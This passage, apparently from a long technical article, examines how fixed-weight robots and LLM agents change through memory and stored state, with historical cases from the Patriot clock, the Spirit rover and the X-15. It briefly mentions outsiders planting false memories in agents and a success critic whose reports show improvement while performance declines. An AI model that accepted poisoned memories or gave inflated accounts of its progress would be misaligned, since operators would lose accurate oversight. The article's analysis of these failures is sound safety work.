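| Apple (of 15) | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Starfruit (of 15) | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Grape (of 15) | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| All (of 45) | 21 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 28 |

The success rate rose from 42% to 62% over four attempts, although only the memory had changed. The gain of nine successes in 45 runs is a little under two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. On the first attempt, the new policy did slightly worse than π0.5 alone.

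Tests of the memory in simulation support the same reading. When the researchers kept feeding a simpler version of VLRLA the history of its first episode, it improved once and then stopped improving. When they erased the history, success stayed near zero, but this result is less informative because a network that has always trained with a history may fail without one for reasons unrelated to learning. In a more telling test, they gave a new run the history of an earlier one. Its initial success rate was about 70% instead of 55% on one task, and 85% instead of 65% on another.

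Perhaps the clearest demonstration involves a power adapter and two plates, one green and one yellow. The instruction is to put the adapter "into the plate", without naming a colour. Only the reward after the first attempt indicates which plate is right. Over 44 runs, the success rate rose quickly once that reward was available. The policy can respond differently to the same table and instruction, depending on what happened earlier.

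Gao and colleagues' policy learns from its own attempts without a reward signal. In one simulated task, it pushes a cube of unknown friction towards a target six times. The researchers trained it to copy a script that was given the friction and found the right speed by repeatedly halving the range of possible speeds, and the policy learned this search method. On the team's memory tasks, its average success rate was 30.1% higher than that of other policies with long histories.

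A longer history does not always help, because a network may rely on irrelevant details of the past. Gao and colleagues therefore added a gate that shuts the memory off when the present view is enough. In the pushing task, the gate was closed 58% of the time. While it is closed, the robot's actions do not depend on the history, so a test run at that time would miss what the robot had learned.

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gave a VLA two kinds of memory, recent images and a written summary of earlier events that the model keeps updating. The robot changed its grasp height after failing to pick up a chopstick, and tried the other side of a fridge door that would not open. It had been trained to adapt this way using examples in which the robot failed and a person took over to show it the right movement, with the failed attempt kept in the model's memory. A version without memory,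 trained on the same corrections, made much less use of them because it had no record of what it had just tried.

### Fast weights and the meaning of "frozen"

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, chose a running state that consists of weights. Their policy has ordinary *slow weights*, which stay fixed in use, and a small set of *fast weights*, which change at every step by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network. For each piece of input, the slow weights produce a question-like signal K and an answer-like signal V. The fast weights W then shift so that a small network f predicts V from K more accurately:

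W(t) = W(t−1) − η × (gradient of the squared error between f(K) and V)

η sets the size of the step. The small network then supplies information about the past to the rest of the policy. At the start of each new attempt, the fast weights return to starting values set by training.

The policy controlled a real two-armed robot in three assembly tasks, one of which takes about five minutes. It scored 79% on average, including credit for partly finished work. The same base model scored 42% without memory, and a version with a simpler recurrent memory scored 56%. Much of the benefit came from keeping track of progress, because several stages of assembly look alike. The policy also recovered from its mistakes, for example by raising a drill and trying again after missing a screw.

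Whether this robot is frozen depends on what we count as a weight. If weights are the numbers that training has set for good, only the slow ones qualify, and the fast ones are running state. This matches the notation, in which the slow weights fix both the policy π and the update rule U, and the fast weights are part of s. In the arm example, the formula for g is a step of gradient descent, so g is a fast weight if we draw it as a connection and an activation if we draw it as a neuron. The arm moves the same way in either case. Operators need to know whether the changes disappear at the end of the job. In Jiang and colleagues' system they do, but if an engineer saved the fast weights and loaded them the next morning, the robot would start the day with its behaviour already changed by the previous day's work.

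### Adaptation that serves another purpose

The makers of these systems wanted them to adapt, so the experiments do not show unintended learning. A network that used the same ability for something its makers had not planned would be more worrying.

Adaptation carries over to new tasks. VLRLA improved on six tasks that its module had not been trained on, and on a real arm it got better at putting a pepper in a pot after training only with fruit, bowls and plates. The designers still defined what counted as success. None of these studies reports a robot whose adaptation came to serve a different goal, but this is weak evidence that it does not happen, because the studies measured only success at the assigned task.

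Adapting to one part of a job may interfere with another part. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that their robot hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after it had been stuck on a difficult rotation for a while. They suggest that the running state had recorded several seconds of a nearly motionless cube and lost the information needed for flips. They did not count these drops, so this remains a plausible guess.

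A faulty sensor could also turn intended adaptation into unintended learning. In the plate experiment, the policy chose a plate based on the reward it had received. If a success detector in a warehouse gave the wrong signal, such a policy would presumably learn to prefer the wrong plate, even though it was adapting as designed.

### How long the learning lasts

What a network learns in its running state lasts only as long as that state, usually minutes in current robots.

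| System | What holds the experience | How far back it reached in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Memory Policy | A window of past images and actions | 24 seconds in the pushing task; up to 10 minutes in a test of memory for colours |
| MEM | Recent images and a written summary | Up to 54 seconds of images; up to 15 minutes of summary |
| RoboTTT | Fast weights | Just over 4 minutes in pretraining |
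| VLRLA | Stored results of earlier processing | Four successive attempts in the fruit task |

Experience that passes out of a window no longer has any effect. Recurrent layers and fast weights have no such cutoff, but their size is fixed, so new experience can overwrite old experience.

A network can perform worse when it runs for longer than it did in training. Jiang and colleagues pretrained versions of their policy on histories of different lengths, and those trained on less than about half a minute did worse than the rest. They suspect this was because the fast weights went through far more updates in use than in training. Torne and colleagues found a similar problem with written memory. When they kept a complete list of past instructions instead of a summary, a robot that repeatedly failed to lift a bowl filled the list with "pick up bowl". Training demonstrations rarely contain such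 repetition, so the list was unfamiliar input and the robot performed worse. The summary avoided this by leaving out the failed attempts.

A reset removes all of this learning. If an operator clears the running state before every job, nothing the policy learned in one job can affect the next through that state. Drift over weeks would need a robot that runs for weeks without a reset, or a way to save the state. Saving it is not difficult, and Shi and colleagues did much the same when they loaded one run's history into another. Torne and colleagues name memory that lasts for weeks or months as a goal for future work.

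## Memory that survives a restart

Stored state can carry the effects of one day's work into the next. Saved experience usually affects behaviour through a four-step cycle. The system records what happened, summarises it, retrieves part of it for a new job and acts. It then records the result, which starts the cycle again.

A hospital delivery robot that keeps written notes might call lift B on Monday while a cleaner on another floor is holding its door. After waiting 30 seconds, the robot gives up and takes lift A.

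| Step | What the robot does | How an error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves "lift B did not come, took lift A, delivered" | The record leaves out the cleaner |
| Summarise | Turns the record into a rule overnight: "lift B is unreliable" | One event becomes a general rule |
| Retrieve | Brings up the rule for every job that needs a lift | The rule reaches jobs unlike Monday's |
| Act | Takes lift A, delivers, and saves another success | No job tests lift B again |

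After a month, the robot has dozens of records of successful trips in lift A and none that contradicts the rule.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the cycle down for text-based agents with fixed weights. In slightly simplified form:

1. context = R(task, records and rules)
2. actions ~ π(· | task, context)
3. records ← records + (task, actions, outcome)
4. rules ← update(rules, records)

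The retrieval method R picks a limited number of items. The records and rules are stored state, so they belong to s in the earlier notation. Lines 3 and 4 are part of the update rule U.

Retrieved records strongly influence what an agent does. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's actions often resemble the stored actions. A stored mistake can therefore spread to similar tasks. Some records also make consistently poor examples, even though they look relevant.

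Nearly all measurements of this cycle come from text-based agents. One of the two robot studies described below used simulated arms and several hundred laboratory trials with real arms, the other used only simulation, and neither followed a robot in service.

### Errors that return after deletion

If an engineer finds and deletes the rule about lift B, the month of records remains, and the next overnight summary may well produce the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. A faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the actions become records, and the records produce a new faulty rule. Something similar may have happened when Tallam restored an agent's old instructions without clearing its memories, and the agent only partly returned to its earlier behaviour.

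Wang and colleagues address this by keeping the records but not the rules. Their agent works out new guidance for each task and then discards it. This only partly breaks the cycle, because the records still show the effects of earlier guidance.

Researchers tested several kinds of memory with three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored both rules and raw records succeeded less often than agents that stored only the records. Agents with temporary guidance did better than the records-only agents in all nine, though sometimes by only a point or two.

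The effect of stored rules also depended on the model. Compared with a plain agent, ExpeL, an older design that stores rules, raised success on the household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0% with one model but cut it from 29.3% to 7.2% with another.

These comparisons show that stored rules can do harm, but not that error reproduction is the reason. The direct evidence for this explanation is an association between earlier and later rules, which could also appear if a model independently made the same mistake twice.

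### Robots that reuse their successes

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-then-Steer*, gave frozen VLAs a memory of their own successful attempts. During each attempt, the system notes what the cameras show and which movements the policy plans. Afterwards a separate network, the *critic*, compares images taken at regular intervals and estimates c, the percentage of the remaining work that the robot completed between them. The critic has one video of a successful demonstration for reference. A running score v combines its estimates:

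v ← v + (100 − v) × c/100

If c is 50, 60 and then 80, the score v rises from 0 to 50, 80 and then 96. If the robot then knocks the object and c is −50, v falls to 94. The system saves an attempt if v reaches 95, but keeps only the part up to the peak, so here it would discard the knock.

In later attempts, the system looks for up to ten saved moments that closely match the present view. It drops any whose movements disagree with the rest and averages the others, giving more weight to closer matches. A VLA such as π0.5 normally starts each plan from random numbers and refines them in steps, guided by the cameras and the instruction. The memory changes the starting point:

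start = (1 − t₀) × remembered movement + t₀ × random numbers

A smaller t₀ gives the memory more influence, and the system lowers t₀ when the saved moments match well and agree with one another. If nothing matches, the policy plans as usual. A version that carried out the remembered movements directly, without refining them, did worse than one with no memory.

On ten long simulated tasks, the memory raised π0.5's average success rate from 92.4% to 94.4%. The researchers also followed one difficult task, putting two moka pots on a stove, for 300 attempts, and the policy's response to it changed during use, as its designers intended. Starting from an empty memory, the policy reached a cumulative success rate of 71.2%, compared with 61.0% without memory. A memory that held only the latest 5,000 moments reached 70.8%.

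Zhao and colleagues also tested two pairs of real arms, running 50 trials for each row below.

| Task | Successes without memory | Successes with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 36 | 40 |
| Pass a cube from one arm to the other | 20 | 26 |
| Put four test tubes in a rack | 9 | 12 |
| Fold a yellow T-shirt | 21 | 25 |
| Fold a white T-shirt | 18 | 23 |
| All (of 250) | 104 | 126 |

The total gain is about two standard errors. The memory probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

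### When the judge of success is wrong

The method depends on the critic because the robot has no other way to identify which attempts to save. Zhao and colleagues tested different saving rules on the ten simulated tasks.

| What the system saves | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4% |
| Every attempt, successful or not | 87.6% |
| Whole attempts that the critic passed | 91.8% |
| The same attempts, cut off at their peak | 94.4% |
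| Attempts that really succeeded | 94.8% |

The system performed worse when it saved everything than when it saved nothing, even though the policy alone failed in fewer than 8% of attempts. Some of this loss came from useless movements at the end of successful attempts, so cutting them off helped.

The critic was right about 97.0% of the attempts it passed, but it passed only 67.8% of the real successes. Zhao and colleagues accept this trade-off because missing a success only slows the memory's growth, while passing a failure contaminates the memory.

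The 97.0% looks less reassuring given the critic's overall accuracy of 67.6%. The three figures are consistent only if about 94% of the attempts actually succeeded and the critic passed roughly 36% of the failures. Few failures entered the memory mainly because few attempts failed.

On a harder task, the same critic could let many failures into the memory. Without memory, the policy succeeded at passing the cube in 40% of trials. At the rates above, the critic would accept about 27 of every 40 successes and 21 of every 60 failures, so about 44% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. The memory did help on that task, so the critic may have been more accurate there, or the later filters may have removed the bad examples. An operator would need to check the critic's accuracy on the actual job.

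A critic's mistakes are also likely to repeat. Suppose it cannot distinguish a test tube that is fully in the rack from one resting on the edge. The system saves the bad placement and steers later attempts towards it, and the critic passes those too. This unintended learning could make more tubes fall over while the critic's reports show steady improvement.

Zhao and colleagues warn that even movements that worked when they were saved may no longer suit the robot after someone moves a camera, changes the layout or recalibrates the arm. Two moments can also look alike but need different actions. The team's system discards its oldest entries when it runs out of space, but does not check whether the surroundings have changed.

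### Correcting only the slow part of a movement

In *Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a memory from a frozen VLA's successful attempts in simulation, then fixed the memory before testing. The robot could benefit from this experience, but nothing it did during the test could change the memory.

The retrieval method compares the whole sequence of images so far with each saved successful attempt, because different moments in a task can look alike. A gripper just above a cup, for example, may be about to pick it up or may have just put it down. With each image in the sequence, the system's position in the saved attempt can stay the same, move forward one step or skip a few. The system chooses the attempt and position that fit best, then reads the movements that came next.

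It then uses the *discrete cosine transform*, which rewrites a movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. The slow waves describe the broad sweep of the arm, and the fast ones describe small, quick adjustments. For each slow wave, the correction is:

corrected size = planned size + 0.1 × (saved size − planned size)

If the planned size is 4.0 and the saved size is 6.0, the corrected size is 4.2. A limit on the difference keeps any single correction small. The correction doesn't change the policy's fast waves or gripper commands.

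| Method | All tasks (2,000 attempts) | Long tasks (500 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 86.4% | 61.6% |
| Full method | 88.4% | 68.6% |
| Retrieval by the latest image only | 86.2% | 63.6% |
| Correction of all waves | 82.6% | 50.0% |

The full method added 41 successes, 35 of them in the long tasks. The overall gain is just under two standard errors if we treat the attempts as independent. Of the ten long tasks, six improved, one stayed the same and three got worse, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss some declines.

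All three memory-based methods used the same saved attempts, yet one raised the overall success rate and another lowered it by almost four points. In the long tasks, correcting all the waves led to success in 34 attempts that the policy alone had failed, but to failure in 92 that it had completed. To predict how a robot's memory will affect its behaviour, an engineer therefore needs to know both what the memory contains and how the robot retrieves and uses it.

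### Memories used in the wrong place

An accurate memory can do harm if the system applies it to an unrelated task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested this with 105 invented professional tasks in which text-based agents had to choose settings for a software tool. In one example, the memory is that the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason to choose a quick check over a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

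The researchers ran each task five times with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased memories. The biased ones described personal traits such as impatience or thrift. The run without memory provided the reference settings. For each kind of memory, the researchers then calculated the share of critical settings that changed to a worse value:

excess degradation = share with biased memories − share with neutral memories

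If a tool has four critical settings, and biased memories spoil two of them while neutral memories spoil none, the excess is 0.5. Subtracting the neutral result removes the effect of giving the agent more text to read.

Across eight models, neutral memories spoiled 5% to 12% of the critical settings, and biased memories spoiled 38% to 83%. The difference ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points. The researchers had repeatedly revised the tasks to make the effect as large as possible, so these are worst-case figures and do not show how often biased memories spoil settings in ordinary use.

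Part of the effect came from shared wording, such as "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between tasks to remove such overlaps, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

The problem also appeared in three widely used memory programs, which often dropped the personal context when selecting what to store. A remark about leisure reading, for example, could become a general preference for speed. The model that later retrieved this preference could not identify it as irrelevant. In such cases, the error occurs when the system writes the memory, before any summary or retrieval.

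Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of spoiled settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral level of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the original tasks, but in 50 harder cases it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

Outsiders may also plant false memories. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) list this among the risks of a memory that an agent can rewrite. They propose recording where each entry came from and checking new entries against protected facts before saving them.

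### Acting on outdated facts

Better retrieval cannot prevent every memory error. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model questions about past conversations and included every necessary fact in the prompt. The model still failed 36 of 306 questions. Language-model judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those failures the model had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts.

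Those 16 cases are 44% of the failures (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%) and about 5% of all the questions. Human annotators blamed outdated facts less often than the automatic judges did, so the true shares are probably lower.

The error accounted for 10 of 14 failures on questions whose answer depended on several conversations, but only 2 of 8 on questions about a fact that had simply changed. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense, because replacing an old number is easier than working out everything else that depended on it.

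The researchers then built a harder test, with 322 questions about 234 invented scenarios. In some, a project's size determines how many outside helpers it needs, and the agent has to recalculate that number when the size later changes. Other scenarios test whether the agent wrongly drops a decision that is still valid.

The same model answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly when it was given the whole conversation. In 64.0% of cases it gave the trap answer built into the scenario, often an outdated value. A memory that recorded which facts had replaced or depended on others raised the share of correct answers to 36.3%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose scenarios in which simple ways of reading a conversation fail.

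The delivery robot could make the same kind of error if it stored a note that a corridor had reopened but kept using a route it had planned around the closure.

### Summaries of summaries

Agents summarise old records because models can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, rare details disappear, a process that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls *summarization drift*. The meaning can also shift. In an example from Lam and colleagues, "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food".

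Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the loss of instructions. They placed 20 unusual project requirements in a long conversation, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the standard three. They then had a model summarise the conversation, add more work and summarise again. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Rounds of summarising | Total compression | Requirements intact |
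|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% |

When a requirement disappeared, the model went back to the usual default without showing doubt. In another test, by contrast, the researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs and then asked the model about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it did not know the rest. An agent may admit that a fact is missing when someone asks for it, but people are unlikely to ask about a rule they don't know is gone.

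The exact percentages may not apply to other systems. Total compression rose with each round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of shorter summaries. Results also varied between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 40% of the drug facts after nearly 37-fold compression, but in a different comparison it kept none after fivefold compression. Zahn and Chana were also arguing for their own memory design, which stores each fact separately.

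Theories differ on how fast such errors grow. Lam and colleagues assume that each summary adds at most a fixed error ε, so the total after T summaries is at most T × ε. If the system repairs its memory from the original records every N summaries, the limit is N × ε plus any error the repair leaves behind. With nightly summaries, the limit after a year is 365ε without repairs, or 7ε plus any leftover error with weekly repairs. Lam and colleagues did not test this experimentally.

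*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that error grows faster without the original records, because a stored mistake affects which memories the system retrieves for the next summary. In that case, each summary can add more error than the last, and Lam and colleagues' assumption fails. Common memory benchmarks do not track error over many rounds, so they cannot show whether this happens.

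Repeated summarising can weaken the influence of recent information as well as old details. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) held an agent's situation fixed and sampled 24 possible next actions with each of three contexts: a summary, a shortened history of the same length and the full history. After repeated compression, recent events had less influence on what the agent did next. The cause could be missing information, a distorted account of progress or poor use of the information that remained.

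Robots that keep written summaries could have the same problems. The robot in *MEM* rewrote its summary during tasks of up to 15 minutes, which is too short to show what would happen over months of nightly summaries.

### The "Agent Drift" simulations

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports some of the largest long-term changes in text-based agents, but its figures come from simulations. In systems that drifted, the share of completed tasks fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and people had to intervene about three times as often. Rath modelled 847 workflows with teams of agents, and the simulation's settings determined which answers counted as correct.

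Rath describes the workflows as simulated and the results as projected, but the paper is easy to misread because its limitations section states that the data "derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and refers to observation windows of up to 18 months. Lam and colleagues cite the paper when they describe how agents reinforce poor ways of working, but its simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

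Rath also proposes an index of twelve measures, including which tools an agent uses, how long its answers are and how often people correct it. Operators could calculate many of these from real agents' logs.

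## Clocks, file systems and self-tuning controls

Machines without neural networks or written notes also keep state in clocks, file directories and adjustable control settings. Changes in that state contributed to the failure of an air-defence battery in 1991, a Mars rover in 2004 and a rocket plane in 1967, although each was running the same program as when it worked.

### The Patriot clock

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles by radar. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

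After detecting a missile, the system predicts where it will appear next and processes radar signals only from that area, the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started, and the program converted the count to seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. Each tick therefore came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

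ticks = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved away from the target.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
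| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift after 100 hours was five times the shift after 20 hours, by which time the system would already have started to lose its targets.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, because it would keep moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and ran for days. The American batteries had no built-in data recorder, and their commanders did not attach portable ones for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot's project office in Alabama learned from their data that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

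The system stops tracking a Scud when the shift reaches 50%. At 20% per eight hours, that takes 20 hours, but the Army did not use the Israeli data to calculate this limit. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. On 21 February, the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how many hours counted as "very long".

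Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a restart every few hours would have kept the error small. The Army released a permanent fix, a program that compensated for the error, on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape carrying the program then took two days to reach Dhahran.

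### Spirit's deleted files

The NASA rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on 21 January, its 18th Martian day. Reeves and Neilson give the engineers' account of the failure and repair in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit saved its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Whenever the computer started, it built a list of these files in its working memory. Deleting a file freed space in the flash memory but left an entry in the list. If a directory had once held 1,000 files and now held ten, the list still had room for 1,000. The amount of working memory the list needed therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held.

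Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One let the list use all the free working memory. The other suspended any task that requested more memory when none was left, instead of returning an error. A health monitor then detected the suspended task and restarted the computer, which rebuilt the same list and ran out of memory again. A restart would have fixed the Patriot's error, which was in its running state, but Spirit's problem persisted through restarts because its cause was in the stored state.

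On the first day, a signal from Spirit dropped out early, and the engineers at first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Several later transmissions failed, including one to a spacecraft orbiting Mars, although two short beeps arrived. By the end of the day, the engineers suspected a fault on the rover and had formed a team to investigate. Over the first three days, they used small clues to narrow down the fault.

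| Clue | What the engineers could conclude |
|---|---|
| Spirit sent a short beep when told to | It could still receive and carry out commands |
| Two separate radio systems failed to return normal data | A badly pointed antenna could not be the whole problem |
| Spirit began answering commands sent at 7.8 bits per second | An automatic fault response had changed its settings |
| A status report listed many restarts | The computer was stuck in a loop |
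| The electronics were warm and the battery was low | Spirit was not switching itself off at night |
| Live data arrived, but no saved data | The program could not read its files in flash memory |

The engineers also knew that Spirit alternated between two copies of its software when it restarted, so a damaged copy was an unlikely cause. That left the flash memory, its file system or the program that read it.

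Spirit could still obey commands between restarts, because its designers had built in delays of 15 minutes or an hour to give people time to intervene. Commands travelled at only 7.8 bits per second, so 100 characters of text would take more than a minute and a half to send. The repair needed only a short command, which made the hardware set a marker that the software checked at start-up, telling it not to use the flash file system. The engineers sent this command repeatedly for over two and a half hours on the 21st day. Spirit then started with an empty file system in working memory, where it took up little space, and the restarts stopped.

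To check that Spirit could switch itself off again, the engineers told it to shut down and, half an hour later, to beep. They heard nothing, which meant the shutdown had worked. The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so they had to send a command each morning to set it again. On the 27th day, they deleted many old files from the journey to Mars, together with their directories. Deleting the directories also removed the leftover entries, and Spirit then started normally. On the 32nd day, they erased and rebuilt the whole file system in case the restarts had corrupted it.

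Warning signs were available before the failure. Spirit had been sending measurements of its free memory, but in a format that the team's usual analysis tools did not read, and nobody examined them until afterwards. Data from a rehearsal on Earth also showed free memory shrinking, but the rehearsals were too short and created too few files to use it all up.

Afterwards, the team monitored free memory and decided to stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes. A software update in April removed the entries for deleted files at each start. The engineers thought a fixed limit on the list's memory was the correct design, but decided against it. Nobody knew how the file system would behave at the limit, and finding out would have delayed the update for a rover with a limited life.

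### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air there, but became effective again within seconds as it came down. One of the three aircraft had a controller, the MH-96, that changed its own *gain* to suit the conditions. The gain was how many degrees the controller moved a tail surface for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation rate.

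NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the rule. The controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was close to instability, and then lowered it enough to keep the oscillation small. Suppose k is the gain and b is the effect of the tail surfaces. A simple version of each correction is:

new error = (1 − k × b) × old error

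In thin air, with b at 0.1 and a gain of 8, each correction leaves 20% of the error. If the air thickens and b rises to 0.3 while the gain stays at 8, each correction multiplies the error by −1.4. An error of 1 degree per second becomes −1.4, then 2.0, then −2.7. The gain has to fall below 6.7 for the swings to die out.

The controller adjusted the gain based on the signals it sent to the tail, so other signals could cause errors in the gain. Electrical noise or turbulence could look like oscillation and make the controller lower the gain too far. A large command from the pilot could overload the electronics, which hid the oscillation and let the gain rise too high. On two flights, this briefly left the pilot unable to control roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch corrections had used up all their movement.

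In most conditions the controller worked well. Over 65 flights, pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. Handling also did not change when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. This compensation is useful in flight, but it makes faults harder to find because it hides their effect on the aircraft's movement. To detect these faults, an engineer has to record the gain as well as the movement.

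The aircraft's last flight was on 15 November 1967. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the trouble began a minute after launch, when an experiment's motor produced electrical arcing. Nobody had required this equipment to be tested in flight conditions. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, during which the pilot, Michael Adams, had no reliable control. The nose drifted to the right, and Adams probably misread an instrument with two display modes. Ground staff saw erratic data and unusually large control movements, but 36 seconds before Adams reported a spin, the flight controller told him he was in good shape.

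Adams recovered from the spin into a steep, inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that the controller's oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the controller off when he changed to manual control, as the procedure required. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground staff had ended the mission when the first faults appeared. NASA's earlier report also blamed the break-up on the loss of effective control after the spin, when control demands in one direction used up the movement needed in another.

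Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the accident without recorded data from the flight. They assumed that one side of the tail lost 80% of its effect after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun, and its gain oscillated, much as in the accident. But Adams recovered from the spin and the simulated aircraft did not, and the 80% was a guess at what the electrical fault had done. The simulation shows that the controller could not cope with a fault of that size, but not that such a fault occurred. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and found that electrical, control and instrument failures had acted together.

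The engineers had known since the test programme that the controller could oscillate near its maximum gain. The risk was inherent in the design, which deliberately kept the aircraft close to instability (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025, *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*).

### Software ageing and planned restarts

The Patriot's clock error is an example of *software ageing*, in which a program gets worse the longer it runs. Other common causes are memory that a program reserves and never releases, files it leaves locked and small errors that build up in its data. In *Software Rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping such programs and restarting them in a clean state, preferably when few people need them.

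A planned restart also interrupts the service, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than the failures it prevents. Suppose a warehouse robot's navigation program runs well for 10 days, then slows down and crashes after another five. Each crash stops the robot for 60 minutes, an average of 4 minutes for each day of operation. A planned restart every 10 days that takes 10 minutes costs only 1 minute a day. But if the restart took 45 minutes, because the robot had to find its position again, it would cost 4.5 minutes a day and the operator would do better to wait for the crash. (The operator may still prefer the restart if a crash could hurt someone.)

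Regular restarts would have been easier for the Patriot. Three a day, at 90 seconds each, would have taken 4.5 minutes in total and kept the range gate within 55 metres of the target. The six batteries at Dhahran could have taken turns restarting.

Choosing the interval between restarts requires a measure of how fast the program is ageing, such as the Israeli data or Spirit's record of free memory. It also helps to know what a restart will erase. Unexpected restarts made Spirit lose track of where its main antenna was pointing. When it next tried to use the antenna, it detected a fault and changed the rate at which it accepted commands, which puzzled the engineers for a day. They had to recalibrate the antenna before using it again.

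### Saved maps and calibration

A mobile robot usually saves its calibration and map so that a restart doesn't erase them. Both can become wrong over months, either because they aren't updated when the robot or building changes, or because the robot updates them badly. The numbers below are invented to show how this happens.

A robot can estimate how far it has travelled by counting wheel turns and multiplying by a stored circumference, say 500 millimetres. If wear reduces the circumference to 495 millimetres, the robot moves 99 metres when it calculates 100. Uneven wear also makes the robot veer. If the wheels are half a metre apart and one is 0.1% smaller than the other, the robot turns by about 1.1 degrees over 10 metres while calculating that it went straight.

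Many robots correct such errors by comparing what their sensors detect with the map, and some also use the comparison to update the stored wheel circumference. This update corrects for worn tyres but can introduce an error on a slippery floor. Suppose the wheels slip by 2% during a wet week, and the robot lowers the circumference from 500 to 490 millimetres to match. When the floor dries, the robot turns its wheels 20.4 times instead of 20 to travel 10 metres, and goes 20 centimetres too far. The error persists through restarts until the robot corrects the number again.

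Map updates can go wrong in a similar way. If the robot's position estimate is off by 20 centimetres when it updates the map, it may save a wall 20 centimetres from its true place. When it later uses that wall to work out its position, it repeats the original error.

A robot's map can also keep showing a temporary object after it is gone. Suppose a mapping program adds 1 to a square's score whenever the sensors find something there, subtracts 1 whenever they find it empty, and treats any positive score as an obstacle. A pallet that blocks an aisle for six weeks and is detected 50 times a day leaves a score of 2,100. After someone removes the pallet, the robot has to detect empty floor 2,100 times to clear the square. Capping the score at 10 would cut this to ten, but if the robot uses the map to avoid the aisle, it may never pass close enough to correct the mistake, just as an agent with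 written notes may never retest a rule it has saved.

### Which of these changes count as learning

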